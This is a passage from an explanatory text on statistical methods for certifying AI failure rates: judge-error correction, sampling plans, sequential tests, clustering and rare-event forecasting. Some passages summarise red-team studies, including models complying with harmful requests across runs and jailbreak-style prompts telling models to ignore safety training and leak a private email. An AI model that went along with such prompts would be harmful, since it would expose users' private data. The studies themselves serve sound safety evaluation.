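With 10,000 judged summaries and 500 human-labelled ones, of which 5 are failures, the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points. The 95% interval around the estimate of 1% runs from zero to about 2.5%, which is too wide to show whether the failure rate meets a 1% threshold. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so judging a million more summaries would hardly narrow the interval.

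The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes its use with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The false-alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable if a large share of pairs are similar, but it would be too large for estimating a failure rate of 1%.

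### "Noisy but Valid"

A developer making a performance claim mainly needs to know whether the failure rate is below the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It starts from the assumption that the system fails too often, and passes the system only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. The steps are:

1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same sample. The tester uses the two sets of labels to estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates.
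2. The tester works out how many outputs the judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly at the threshold.
3. The tester lowers that figure to allow for chance in both samples, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates.
4. The judge labels a large sample. The system passes if the judge flags a smaller share than the lowered figure.

In symbols, the cut-off is

F + (D − F)α − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²D(1 − D)/m₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m₀],

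where α is the acceptance threshold and α′ is the first part of the formula, F + (D − F)α. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold.

For the recruitment assistant, α′ is 2.88%. With 10,000 judged summaries and 500 human-labelled ones, the cut-off falls to about 1.8%. The judge flags 2% of good summaries, so even a perfect assistant would usually fail. With 5,000 human labels, the cut-off is about 2.45%, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.51% would pass about half the time. The judge makes the test worse in this case, because with the 5,000 human labels alone, an assistant could have a true failure rate of about 0.77% and still pass about half the time.

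Feng and colleagues derived a condition for when a judge helps. With large samples, their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good system only if

(D − F)² > [α²D(1 − D)/R + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)],

where R is the system's true failure rate. For a threshold of 1%, a true rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 90%, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.23%.

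The published experiments used much higher thresholds. In simulations with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test kept wrong passes below 5% and outperformed human labels alone when the judge was good. When Feng and colleagues fixed the judge's detection rate at 95% and raised its false-alarm rate to 50%, the advantage disappeared. They found broadly similar patterns with small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and with judges that rated the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot. A version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates did best throughout, which shows how much power the developer loses by estimating them.

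Their worked examples show what can go wrong with very few labels. They picked four samples of 25 human labels, all for the same judge and classifier, to show cases where the two tests disagreed. The estimated false-alarm rates were 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. In the first case, the high estimate made the cut-off too lenient, and the test passed a classifier whose 41% error rate exceeded the 30% threshold.

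Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong pass is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus error terms that shrink as the samples grow. The theorem doesn't give the size of those terms for a particular test, so the guarantee is weaker than their description of it as valid for finite samples suggests. They acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is extremely small. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the detection rate would be unknown.

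The test also assumes that the human labels are correct, that both samples come from the same population, and that the judge's error rates are the same in both. The developer must choose the judge using separate data, because trying several judges on the labelled sample and keeping the most favourable one would make a wrong pass more likely.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines a few human labels with many machine ones, but it doesn't estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the small sample and adjusts it according to whether that sample looks unusual to the judge:

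estimate = human rate in small sample + λ × (judge's rate in large sample − judge's rate in small sample).

Suppose that people fail 12 of 1,000 summaries, or 1.2%. The judge flags 3.2% of them but only 2.88% of the large sample. The small sample was probably a little worse than usual, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets how much of the 0.32-point difference to subtract. The original method subtracts all of it (λ = 1), which gives 0.88%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which for this judge is about 0.3 and gives 1.1%. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human labels.

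The gain is modest when failures are rare. With unlimited judge labels, the judge in this example would make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,380. That still saves work, whereas the test in *Noisy but Valid* would be weaker than human labels alone. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were usually more likely than their test to pass a good system. They defend their approach as a way to see how good the judge is and what kinds of errors it makes.

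Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the small sample comes from a different population than the large one. The older correction still works in that case, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. For a performance claim, prediction-powered inference is usually the safer choice, because a tester can draw both samples at random from the same population but can't keep a judge's error rates constant.

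### Judges that share the system's errors

A judge's error rates depend partly on which model's answers it is marking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A common measure of a judge's quality is the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, this gap was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 and 0.09. When Fiedler used error rates from one model's answers to correct both models' scores, a comparison of the corrected scores favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

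*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Some judges especially overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. The paper recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it evaluates.

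Suppose the recruitment assistant's developer plants obvious errors in summaries and finds that the judge catches 90% of them. The assistant's real errors are subtler, and the judge catches only 45%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the judge will flag 2.86% of summaries, and the corrected estimate will be 0.98%. The assistant will appear to meet a 1% threshold when its true failure rate is twice that. Planted errors are a poor substitute for the system's own failures, though developers may be tempted to use them because natural errors are so rare.

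Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula for the number of independent votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that they were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models even repeated nearly all the confident errors of one automated judge that was not a language model.

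If every judge accepts the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that estimates based on agreement alone fail here. Someone independent has to check outputs that the judges passed. In the example with 288 flags, people could check all 288 and remove the 198 false alarms, but they would find the 10 missed failures only by reading some of the other 9,712 summaries. A buyer or a regulator such as the FDA should ask how many unflagged outputs people checked and how they chose them.

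## How many outputs to test

The recruitment assistant's developer has a definition of failure and people who can apply it. The developer still needs a sampling plan, which sets how many outputs the testers score, how they choose them and how many failures they allow. The arithmetic is simplest when the testers make no scoring errors. Such errors usually increase the number of outputs they need to score.

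Factories faced this problem a century ago. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect buyers from bad deliveries at the lowest inspection cost, and the US military later applied the approach to bullets. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but shipping them untested could end in disaster on the battlefield. Inspectors therefore test a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. The current international standard for such plans, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process.

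The developer can treat all the summaries that version 2.3 would write for its use population as one large batch, even though software has no batches.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of applications. One randomly chosen summary passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this last probability must be at most 5%:

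(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Limit on the failure rate | Outputs needed, with no failures | Shortcut, 3/p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Making the limit ten times tighter requires ten times as many outputs. If two recruiters each spend 15 minutes on a summary, the 1% test takes about 150 hours of their time and the 0.01% test about 15,000. Raising the confidence level requires a smaller increase, to 459 outputs for 99% confidence in the 1% limit.

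The same rule applies to safety tests, in which testers count how often a model complies with harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such requests, is large enough to support a 1% limit. A 0.1% limit would need almost six times as many requests.

### The buyer's risk and the developer's risk

A test that allows no failures protects the buyer well but often rejects good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes the 299-output test only about 22% of the time. An assistant with a 0.1% failure rate still has a 26% chance of failing the test. To pass 95% of the time, the assistant would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, or one summary in 5,800.

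According to ASQ, a professional society for quality engineers, Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed the concepts of consumer's risk and producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad product passes, and the producer's risk is the chance that a good one fails. A plan that allows a few failures can reduce the producer's risk without raising the consumer's, but the testers have to score more outputs. Each of these plans gives a system with a 1% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing:

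| Failures allowed | Outputs tested | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

If a developer believes the true failure rate is near 0.1%, allowing one failure is probably worth testing the extra 174 summaries. At a rate of 0.5%, the developer would need to test about 2,550 summaries and allow 17 failures to pass 90% of the time, and improving the product might cost less.

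A clean result is also weaker evidence than "95% confidence" may suggest. A system with a 0.5% failure rate is only about 4.5 times as likely to pass the 299-output test as one with a 1% rate. Kaur calculates that it takes 138 clean outputs to double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 to multiply them by ten.

The plans in the table require the developer to prove its claim. Someone checking a claim that the developer has already published may instead presume it is correct unless the sample contradicts it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) covers tests of a declared quality level, and most of its plans allow at most a 5% risk of contradicting a correct declaration. An auditor who applied that limit to 299 summaries and a declared failure rate of 1% would need to find at least seven failures to contradict the developer. Finding none would prove the claim,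 but finding one to six would neither prove nor contradict it. A regulator therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof before anyone draws a sample.

### Exact intervals

A pass or fail doesn't show how close the result was. A confidence interval gives the range of failure rates that fit the data. The usual formula, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. If none of 20 summaries fails, it gives 0% plus or minus zero, which implies certainty that the assistant never fails, and 20 summaries can't establish that.

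In 1934, statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact method for calculating an upper limit on a true failure rate from test results. If testers find 2 failures in 1,000 summaries, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.63%. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or fewer failures only 5% of the time.

The sampling plans above follow from the same calculation. A plan that allows two failures uses 628 outputs because two failures in 628 give an upper limit of just under 1%.

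A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit, and it divides the 5% between the two ends. For 2 failures in 1,000 outputs, it runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. Dividing the 5% raises the upper limit, which matters for a borderline claim. With no failures in 299 outputs, the upper limit is 1.0% if one-sided but 1.2% if two-sided. If the claim is only that failures are rare enough, the developer should specify a one-sided limit in advance.

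### Stopping early

Scoring is expensive, so testers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary significance test doesn't allow them to keep checking the results as data comes in, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that a tester who keeps collecting data and rerunning the test will eventually get the desired result even if it is false. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

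Extending a test after seeing failures raises the chance of passing a system that should fail, even if the developer does it only a few times. Suppose a developer plans to test 299 outputs, finds one failure, and extends the test to 473 with one failure allowed. If the system fails that test too, the developer extends it to 628 and then 773. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate, but together they pass it about 11% of the time.

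Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. Many recent ones use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the assistant fails at least 1% of the time. The gambler starts with one dollar and suspects that the true rate is 0.2%. After every good summary, the money grows by a factor of 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. After every failure, it shrinks by a factor of 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the assistant really fails 1% of the time, the game is fair, because

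0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long they play. The developer can therefore check the total after every summary, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and claim 95% confidence. That takes 373 summaries if none fail, 574 if one fails and 775 if two fail. Fixed plans that allow the same numbers of failures need 299, 473 and 628. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about a fifth to a quarter more scoring, but it lets a developer who meets a failure keep testing without breaking the rules. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2% would need about 620 summaries on average.

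The developer has to choose the suspected rate before the test. If it chose zero, every good summary would multiply the money by 1/0.99, and a single failure would reduce it to zero. The total would pass 20 after 299 good summaries without a failure, the same number the zero-failure rule requires.

Newer methods also let testers choose which cases to score. *CELEUS* (2026) favours cases likely to be informative and adjusts for the uneven selection, so its guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops. It requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the pool of test cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor follow up on suspicious results with more cases of the same kind. This is an efficient way to show that a weakness exists, but it does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

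### Outputs that fail together

All of these numbers assume independent outputs. Suppose the developer generates ten summaries from each of 30 applications. That gives 300 outputs, but if the assistant gets one summary of an application wrong, it will probably get others of the same application wrong too. In the extreme case, all ten summaries of an application pass or fail together, and the test is only as informative as 30 independent outputs. With no failures, the upper limit would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

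Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of outputs in each group, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, the outputs can be treated as independent, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single output. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

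*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, provides a real case. It collected 2,400 outputs, with an average of 20 for each prompt, and measured ρ at 0.258. The design effect was

1 + 19 × 0.258 ≈ 5.90,

so the 2,400 outputs were worth about 407 independent ones. Their confidence interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as a naive calculation would suggest.

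Running the same prompts more times soon stops helping, because the effective number of outputs per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.258, a million runs of one prompt provide less information than four independent outputs. The limit is even lower for repeated ratings from one automated judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found, on one benchmark, that the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

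Prompts written from one template cause the same problem less visibly. A tester could produce 300 applications from one CV by changing the name, the employer and the dates. If the assistant can read that layout, it will probably pass all 300. Real applications can form groups too. If 300 of them come from 20 employers, 15 from each, and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.7 and the sample provides about as much information as 176 independent applications.

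The developer should measure ρ on the failures themselves, not on a general quality score, because the effect of grouping depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 grouped results were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. If failures are rare, a test may find none, and it then provides no information about whether failures cluster. The safest course is to draw applications at random from many employers and generate one summary from each application, which avoids the groups.

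### One run or many

Repeated runs are useful for showing how stable the system is on a particular input. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the software's random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new run. An automated judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

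Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. When only the seed changed, 13% to 24% received different labels at a temperature of 1, and 5% to 12% did even at a temperature of zero.

Some of this inconsistency came from the judge and the three-way scale rather than the models. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. With the three-way scale, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label across the four models. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. He didn't test larger models, which may be steadier.

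For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the most common label across all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. Larsen concludes that single-run tests are insufficient and recommends at least three runs per request.

That advice suits a tester who wants a verdict on each request. A developer estimating an overall failure rate is better off using the same effort to test new requests. If a model complies with a request in 7 of 20 runs, a single run will fail 35% of the time, which is the correct contribution to the average. Taking the most common label would record that request as safe and understate the failure rate.

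The number of runs also matters when users can try more than once. Larsen saw full compliance at least once in 454 combinations of request and model, and in half of these, a user who kept trying could expect to get it within about two attempts. Even if few outputs fail, a user who can regenerate them may still be likely to see a failure, so a claim about such a product should include the failure rate per user session.

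### Writing the population as a program

A tester who takes prompts from a convenient list can't say what population they represent. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language in which the tester defines the population and draws independent prompts from it. The tester first lists the elements of a scenario, such as a car, a road barrier and heavy rain, and the links between them. The program picks a random combination using weights the tester has set, turns it into a prompt, sends it to the model and checks the answer. After repeating this a fixed number of times, it calculates an exact interval for the share of correct answers.

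One Lumos program tests whether a model that reads images can identify when a car should brake. The program puts either a barrier or nothing on a rainy road, and a driving simulator draws the scene. The program then prompts the model to answer whether the car needs to stop. No human has to label the picture, because the program's choice of barrier or nothing determines the right answer.

Each run starts from the same state with fresh random numbers, which keeps the prompts independent. The tools the program calls must also store nothing between runs and behave the same way throughout. The interval would be invalid if a judge reused stored answers or if its provider updated it halfway through.

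Chaudhary and colleagues ran six driving tests on two small models, with a stated 200 samples for each. Asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather, with a 95% interval of 78% to 88%. In heavy rain its accuracy fell to 6.0%, with an interval of 3% to 10%. (A score of 83.2% is impossible with 200 yes-or-no results, though 208 correct answers out of 250 would fit both the score and the interval.)

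The paper presents the rain result as a critical safety failure, but the correct answer in that test was always "yes", so the model's mistake was to refuse a turn it could have made. Both models did better in rain on the braking question, where the interval for Qwen2-VL rose from 49–61% to 79–90%. Rain may make the models more cautious, which would improve their braking answers but worsen their right-turn answers. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on the right-turn test, so that certificate is weak evidence about driving unless the reader also has results for situations where the answer is "no".

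A second set of tests measured how often models revealed a private email address when the prompt began with randomly assembled instructions to ignore their safety training. Lumos used a tool called Beaver, which calculates limits on the probability of a leak across all the outputs a model could produce for a prompt. Averaged over ten tests of 50 prompts each, the limits were 24% to 48% for Qwen3 4B and 10% to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the testers instead generated one output per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval was 1% to 6% for both. The higher figures cover outputs that the default settings would rarely or never select, so the lower figures are closer to what users would experience with a product that ships with fixed settings.

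A Lumos certificate is only as relevant as the population the programmer specified. For the recruitment assistant, real applications are available and would support the developer's claim better than thousands of artificial CVs, which a program could generate by combining job titles, career gaps and qualifications. Lumos is more useful where real cases are scarce or dangerous to collect. It also makes the tester's assumptions easy to inspect, since anyone can read the weights and object to them.

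### Testing again after an update

After a planned update, the developer repeats the full test on a new sample. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a check that requests a single token and compares the model's probabilities for it with earlier ones. The paper reports running this check hourly on 189 online model services from 10 providers for more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes were pervasive. It puts the cost of its monitoring at $0.14 a year, against $146 and $332 for two alternatives. This shows that a model has probably changed, but not whether the summaries have become worse, so the developer should repeat the full test when the check detects a change.

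A single surprising output is weak evidence that a system has changed. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change at the provider was the cause, but ordinary random variation could have produced the same result.

Suppose the developer tests 300 summaries every month and raises an alarm if any of them fails. If the failure rate rises to 1%, the check has about a 95% chance of catching it in the first month. But if the rate stays at an acceptable 0.1%, about a quarter of the months will still produce a false alarm, and the chance of a year without one is less than 3%. Staff who investigate three false alarms a year will probably begin to ignore the alarms.

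With 773 summaries a month and three failures allowed, the check detects a rise in the failure rate to 1% just as often, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.8% a month. To reduce testing, the developer can test 300 summaries and draw the larger sample only after an alarm. This almost eliminates false alarms, but a system with a 1% failure rate can now pass at either stage, so the monthly detection rate drops to about 90%. The developer should calculate that rate in advance and state it in the plan.

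Testing each month separately also wastes information, since two failures in March and two in April are more worrying together than either pair alone. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point methods, which combine results over time and raise an alarm when the accumulated evidence crosses a limit. A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. ISO's switching rules for factory inspection use a simpler version of the same idea. A run of poor results leads to stricter inspection, and consistently good quality allows smaller samples.

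### How a plan is spoiled

The guarantees depend on decisions the developer makes before seeing any results, and a buyer can't tell from the final figure whether the developer kept to them.

Lowering the required confidence level after the test undermines the plan. A single failure in 299 outputs fails the test at 95% confidence but passes at 80%, so a developer could announce success and mention the confidence level only in small print. A developer could also divide the results into groups and advertise one that passed. If ten kinds of application each had a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tested 299 outputs from each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one group passed at 95% confidence. A developer can honestly report an exact upper limit on the failure rate after the test, provided it does so for everything it tested.

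Another way is to retest until the product passes. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test each time. After 14 attempts with fresh samples, it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A report covering only the passing attempt would show nothing wrong.

Tuning on the test cases damages the claim most. Suppose 4 of the 299 summaries fail, and the developer rewrites the prompt until all 299 pass. The second result shows that the developer fixed four known summaries, but it gives no reliable upper limit on the failure rate for new applications, because the developer chose this version for its success on these ones. Rerunning the old cases is still a sensible check that an update hasn't brought back old faults, but the claim needs cases that nobody involved in development has seen. An outside tester could hold them until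 the developer has finalized the version.

Developers need to repair faults and try again, so a plan can divide the 5% risk among the attempts. The first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. If no failures are allowed, the first attempt needs 368 outputs and the second 437, each from a fresh sample. The total chance of approving a version with a failure rate of 1% or more stays below 5% however many attempts the developer makes, as long as it counts every attempt.

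## What a test sample cannot show

Even if the recruitment assistant passes its 299-summary test, the claim that it fails at most 1% of the time covers only applications like those in the sample, from candidates who aren't trying to trick the software. The claim also holds only if the assistant behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. And for a system with many more users, a 1% limit may be far too loose.

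### Very rare failures

Engineers who certify aircraft software met the problem of rare failures decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long they would have to run such software to see a single failure. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

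Testing still takes too long if testers fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean record should reassure someone with no other evidence. After a failure-free period t₀, they calculated the probability of getting through a further period t without a failure as

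t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without a failure for as long again as it already has. Suppose a text system that answers a million requests a day has produced 30,000 clean outputs in testing, enough to support a 0.01% limit on its failure rate. It will handle its next 30,000 requests in about 43 minutes. By this formula, it has a 50% chance of getting through them without a failure, and about a 3% chance of getting through the first day.

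Other evidence can justify more confidence, but only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe in the million-hour figure before testing. A good track record adds little. If a company's method has worked on all n of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work on the next, or about 92% after ten successes.

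Driverless cars are hard to test for the same reason. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the driverless death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

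Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It accumulated them by running the service, long after it had to decide whether the cars were safe enough to release. The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, as Strigini pointed out in an exchange quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but Waymo has meanwhile added airports and new districts. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner, after a few million miles by Kalra and Paddock's estimate. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, which is good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths.

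For the text system with a million requests a day, a 0.01% limit permits 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. Stricter limits quickly become expensive to test:

| Average failures permitted | Failure rate | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion |

A computer can generate 3 million outputs much faster than a car can drive 275 million miles. For a system that receives one input a day but takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only 1.3 years. Scoring the outputs is harder. At half an hour of recruiters' time per summary, 3 million summaries would take 1.5 million hours, and an automated judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 60,000 false alarms even if every summary was good. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote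 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the scoring. For this reason they refused to name a fixed failure rate below which testing becomes useless.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer can learn more from each test query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given failure its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries:

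1. The tester draws queries, perhaps 1,000, at random from the population that the product will serve.
2. The tester runs each query many times and records the share of outputs that fail. If the failure is one specific piece of text, the tester can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which is much cheaper.
3. The tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and keeps the ten highest scores.
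4. The tester plots these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts that, under fairly general conditions, such points will lie close to a straight line.
5. The tester extends the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000, and converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in 10,000 runs (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 runs (10⁻³). On the straight line, the exponent shrinks in size by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it shrinks by a quarter each time, from −4 to −3, then to −2.25 and −1.69. The worst query in 10,000 should fail about 0.56% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. The tester can also combine the forecasts into the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which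 can be high even if no single query fails often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

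The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can distort them. Even 1,000 queries may not reach the part of the curve where the straight line begins. The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same population. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether to delay a release, but it can't replace an acceptance test because it has no confidence limit.

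Newer methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, and gives less weight to failures that the original model was less likely to produce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using this method to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 outputs would have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. But the method estimates the risk for one query at a time, and the tester needs access to the model's internals to alter it.

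*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids the need for access by working in stages. It keeps the prompts that caused the most extreme behaviour, generates similar ones and repeats the process. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used the program to measure excessively long or repetitive outputs, with as few as 200 test runs. But it builds its prompts from random numbers, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often real users will see the behaviour.

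### A sample from the wrong population

Suppose the recruitment assistant fails on 0.4% of short CVs and 4% of long ones. The developer tests it on applications from employers who mostly hire graduates, then sells it to an employer who hires experienced staff:

| | Short CVs | Long CVs | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | 90% | 10% | 0.76% |
| New customer | 60% | 40% | 1.84% |

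The same software meets a 1% threshold in the test but misses it badly at the new customer. The rate exceeds 1% when more than a sixth of the CVs are long. Testing another million applications from the original employers would only measure the 0.76% more precisely. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it from one environment to another.

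In simple cases, *stratified sampling* lets customers convert the test results to their own mix. The tester draws a set number of cases from each group and reports each group's failure rate, and customers weight the rates by their share of each group. If the developer wants a single claim for every mix, it can require the assistant to pass the 299-output test in both groups. No mix can have a higher failure rate than its worst group, so an assistant whose failure rate exceeds 1% for any customer has at most a 5% chance of passing both tests. This takes 598 summaries and makes it harder for a good product to pass. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% in both groups would pass both tests only 55% of the time.

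Waymo also reports results for individual cities. Once its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it could report 86% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers, without relying on its record in Phoenix. But a developer can only stratify by differences that somebody has thought of.

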